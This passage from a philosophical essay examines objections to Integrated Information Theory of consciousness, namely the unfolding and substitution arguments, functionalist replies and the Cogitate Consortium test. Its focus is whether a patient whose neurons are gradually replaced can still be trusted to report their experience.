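The new requirement could even make matters worse for Joe, the half-replaced patient. Nothing could lead him to judge that he sees tepid pink, so that experience seems to be out of his reach. If so, the requirement implies that he doesn't have it. IIT already implies that he doesn't experience bright red, so he would see no colour at all while he praised the uniforms, and he would be even more mistaken than before. To make him right, Moon and Pae would have to let his judgments, or the processing behind them, help determine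 what he experiences, and that would take them much closer to functionalism.

### The unfolding argument

Moon and Pae ask whether a believer in IIT can be certain of the theory's starting point. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, ask whether any experiment could support the theory. Their target is every theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact and not on the function they perform together. Besides IIT, this includes recurrent processing theory. They argue:

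1. Science relies on physical measurements. In research on consciousness, these are reports, or other measurements that reliably go along with reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. We can't decide in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

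If the feed-forward network is conscious, IIT is false. If it isn't, then according to Doerig and colleagues no experiment could show this, and IIT is outside science. They imagine two robots that behave identically, one with feedback and one without, and argue that the only reason to think just one of them is conscious is a prior belief in IIT.

One of their examples is close to gradual replacement. A surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant, which receives and sends the same signals as the tissue it replaced. The patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. Every hearing experiment gives the same results as before, but IIT implies that her experience of sound has changed.

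Unlike Chalmers's chips, the implant doesn't preserve the organization of the neurons it replaces, so his principle doesn't imply that the patient still hears the rain. This doesn't affect Doerig and colleagues' argument, which is only that nobody could ever find out that she doesn't hear it.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. We could insert a device with a great deal of integrated information, such as Aaronson's grid, into a feed-forward network that does some task, then add a second feed-forward network that undoes whatever the device did to the signal. The outputs would stay the same, but the system would now contain something that IIT counts as highly conscious. Doerig and colleagues use the same method to change *what* a system experiences. In principle, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

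Critics who make the replacement argument accept that integrated information may be a good marker of consciousness in people, since a brain that has to fit inside a skull will tend to use feedback, which integrated information requires. But they reject the further claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information.

Usher and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that feed-forward networks can approximate functions, but a network with feedback also has a changing internal state and can keep itself active without input, as the brain seems to do in dreams. This dispute matters less because the critics later offered another version of the argument. According to Usher and colleagues, it replaces the feed-forward network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a real brain. Tononi and Koch say this machine would experience next to nothing, so they can't object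 that it would behave differently from a person.

### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem isn't specific to IIT. They start with what it takes to test any theory of consciousness. An experiment yields internal data, *i*, such as a brain scan, and report data, *r*, such as a button press. The theory uses *i* to predict which experiences the subject might be having, and the experimenter uses *r* to infer which experience the subject is having. The theory fails the test when

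inf(*r*) ∉ pred(*i*)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

Kleiner and Hoel then make two assumptions. The first, *independence*, is that the internal data could differ while the reports stayed the same. The second is that the theory is minimally informative, meaning that for any internal data, some other internal data would lead to an incompatible prediction.

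Suppose a person says "my head hurts", and a theory correctly predicts a headache from a scan of her brain. Because the theory is informative, it would predict something incompatible with a headache from some other internal data, *i*′. Because of independence, some possible system has the internal data *i*′ and still says "my head hurts". The experimenter infers a headache in both cases, but the theory predicts one only in the first. The same argument applies to every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or "every single inference operation is wrong".

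Someone could avoid this by denying independence and making a theory's predictions depend strictly on reports, but the theory would then be unfalsifiable. For example, if a behaviourist says that a system has a headache whenever it behaves as if it did, the prediction can never disagree with what we infer from the system's behaviour.

The proof shows less than the phrase "every single inference operation is wrong" suggests. It shows that for every report there is at least one possible system for which either the theory or the inference is wrong, not that the inference is wrong for every system that makes the report. A defender of IIT can say that "my head hurts" is good evidence of a headache when a person says it and bad evidence when a simulation does. Kleiner and Hoel treat the words as equally good evidence from both, which IIT's defenders deny.

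### Whether functionalists face the same problem

Doerig and colleagues thought functionalist theories were safe. One example they gave is global workspace theory, on which a person is conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its processes. They pointed out that a feed-forward network could do this too, so unfolding the brain wouldn't change the theory's prediction.

Usher and colleagues reply that different algorithms, like different wiring, can produce the same reports. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or by dividing the list into smaller lists and sorting those, with the same result. Block's giant look-up table could likewise give all of a person's answers without working anything out. If reports are the only evidence, no experiment could show that the person's algorithm is conscious and the table is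 not, so the unfolding argument would rule out most functionalist theories too. Usher and colleagues quote the critics' answer that the table also has a workspace if we define a workspace by its function, and they think this turns functionalism into behaviourism.

Both sides have claimed a proof. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that no substitutions exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the substitution argument to functionalist and computational theories in general. It replaces a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes, it no longer matches the reports, and the theory is false. If the prediction never changes, the details of the original program didn't matter, and the theory is trivial.

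Whether a functionalist theory undermines its own evidence seems to depend on how much internal detail it includes. A theory based only on inputs and outputs allows no substitutions, but it also can't distinguish a person from a look-up table. Kanai and Ma's revised functionalism includes internal mechanisms, so it can assign different experiences to systems that give the same reports.

Chalmers is in a similar position. If he said outright that a look-up table lacks experience, reports couldn't confirm his claim. He therefore can't easily use the unfolding argument against IIT, but his own argument doesn't depend on it.

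### Testing the theory on people

IIT's defenders reply that we should test the theory on people before applying it to anything else. *Only what exists can cause* proposes judging the theory by how well it explains and predicts experience in "the one case we are sure of, our own experience and our own brain". Albantakis and Tononi write in *What we are is more than what we do* that the behavioural and neural signs of consciousness are useful for predicting what a healthy adult experiences. For infants, patients with brain damage, animals and machines, they think we also need a theory of what experience is.

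*A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, 2020) was among the first responses to Doerig and colleagues. According to Usher and colleagues, Negro, Albantakis, and Tsuchiya and his co-authors all object that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. Albantakis adds that we have little reason to think a feed-forward robot is conscious, since research on people suggests that consciousness needs feedback and gives no sign that feed-forward circuits contribute to it.

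Usher and colleagues, who include both Negro and Tsuchiya, set three conditions for trusting a report:

- We have no reason to suspect that the person is lying or hiding something.
- The mechanisms that connect experience to speech and movement are working.
- The system is similar to us in relevant ways, such as its brain structures and how it processes information.

Patients with covert awareness fail the second condition, so their silence doesn't show that they are unconscious. A feed-forward robot fails the third, so its reports of experience are not a counterexample to IIT.

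They also describe experiments that they think avoid circularity. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in one area of their own brains and notice whether their experience changes, or do the same to volunteers and ask them. They could also strengthen feedback in someone in dreamless sleep and find out whether the person starts to dream. Interpreting the results would not require assuming that feedback matters.

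This is a good answer to the charge that theories like IIT are untestable. If disrupting feedback never affected what anyone experienced, that would count heavily against IIT. But the test can't show whether feedback matters in itself or only because of what it does in an ordinary brain. Like an anaesthetic, the pulse disrupts functional organization too, so Chalmers would also expect experience to change. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace the feedback with a circuit that did the same job without feedback. Usher and colleagues reply that this objection affects only theories that claim to cover non-human systems.

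One proposed response is a "humility principle", under which we say nothing for now about systems very different from us. The other is to extend what we learn from people to those systems, by analogy or by looking for the best explanation. Defenders of IIT can't adopt the humility principle and still claim that a simulated brain would experience almost nothing. To keep that claim, they need an argument that human consciousness depends on the brain's physical connections and not just on its functional organization.

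The largest direct test of IIT so far shows how much such research relies on reports. The Cogitate Consortium, which tested IIT against global workspace theory with the help of supporters of both, published its results in *Nature* in 2025. It recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols. The participants pressed a button when they saw certain targets, and the researchers assumed that they also saw the pictures they didn't report. This assumption is reasonable, but it rests on what people say in similar situations and on what the researchers would see themselves. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did, as IIT's supporters had predicted, but the sustained synchrony they expected among areas there didn't appear. Their predictions about people can therefore turn out to be wrong, but these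 predictions concerned where and when brain activity would occur. Nobody calculated Φ, and we can't tell from the results whether a simulation with the same activity pattern would see anything.

### Where trust in the patient's reports would end

Before the replacement begins, a patient meets all three conditions for trusting a report. If IIT is right, the patient's reports about their experience are no longer evidence once the replacement is complete. Defenders of IIT therefore have to explain when we should stop believing the patient.

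They don't have to name an exact neuron. If we have tested a kitchen scale only with weights up to five kilograms, we can trust it less and less above that without naming a point where it fails. But we could test the scale with a heavier weight. We have no independent way to check a patient's experience, so we can't find out whether their reports become less reliable.

The three conditions don't settle the matter either. The patient isn't lying. The signals that lead to speech still arrive as before, but whether they still convey an experience is the point in dispute. The brain processes information as before at the level of neurons, but its physical structure is different, so whether it is still similar "in relevant ways" depends on whether function or structure is relevant. If defenders of IIT answer that question by measuring integrated information, they are using the theory to decide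 which evidence can count against it.

The hearing implant is the most difficult case for defenders of IIT, because most of the patient's brain is untouched. People already hear with cochlear implants, which do part of the work of the inner ear, and we believe them when they say they hear. Defenders of IIT can believe them too, since the inner ear is not part of the complex. But suppose a feed-forward implant replaced a part of the cortex that was in the complex. The patient would follow conversations and enjoy music, yet IIT would imply that she had lost the experience of sound. Its defenders would have to disbelieve a conscious, rational person with a mostly ordinary brain when she said she heard music.

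Defenders of IIT could appeal to the evidence that feed-forward circuits don't contribute to human experience. Much of it comes from the cerebellum. People with extensive damage there go on describing their experiences much as before, so researchers infer that the cerebellum contributes little to experience. This inference assumes that if the reports don't change, the experience probably hasn't changed much. The same assumption implies that the implant patient can still hear the music. Defenders of IIT need a reason other than IIT itself to accept the assumption for the cerebellum and reject it for the implant.

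Usher and colleagues suggest that we might one day test ideas about other systems by giving our own brains implants that mimic the structures of those systems. An implant that sent the same signals as before would have the same problem as Schneider's Chip Test. If it sent different signals, those signals alone might explain a change in the patient's reports.

### The critics' rejoinder

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) returned to the subject after the first replies. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, they argue that first-person experience can't be the foundation of a science by itself. Researchers can measure it only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. The three also reject the idea that a person's own experience gives them a "ground truth" that needs no support from data.

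They then extend the argument to IIT's axioms. In their view, IIT makes experience so independent of anything we can measure that we can't trust what people say about it. But the axioms depend on what people say about their experience, so accepting IIT means rejecting its axioms. This is close to Moon and Pae's paradox, but it concerns reports instead of private certainty, so it also applies to someone who feels sure of being conscious.

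Herzog and colleagues go too far if they mean that IIT makes everyone's reports untrustworthy. IIT implies that reports would be wrong in some systems that nobody has built. Its defenders can still say that people's reports are usually correct, because in ordinary brains the right physical structure and functional organization occur together.

Defenders of IIT can't use the theory to establish that people's reports of their experience are correct, because their evidence for IIT depends on such reports. They have to assume from the start that ordinary people are mostly right about their own experience. Functionalists assume this too and can keep doing so throughout the neuron replacement, whereas defenders of IIT have to give up the assumption before the last neuron is replaced.
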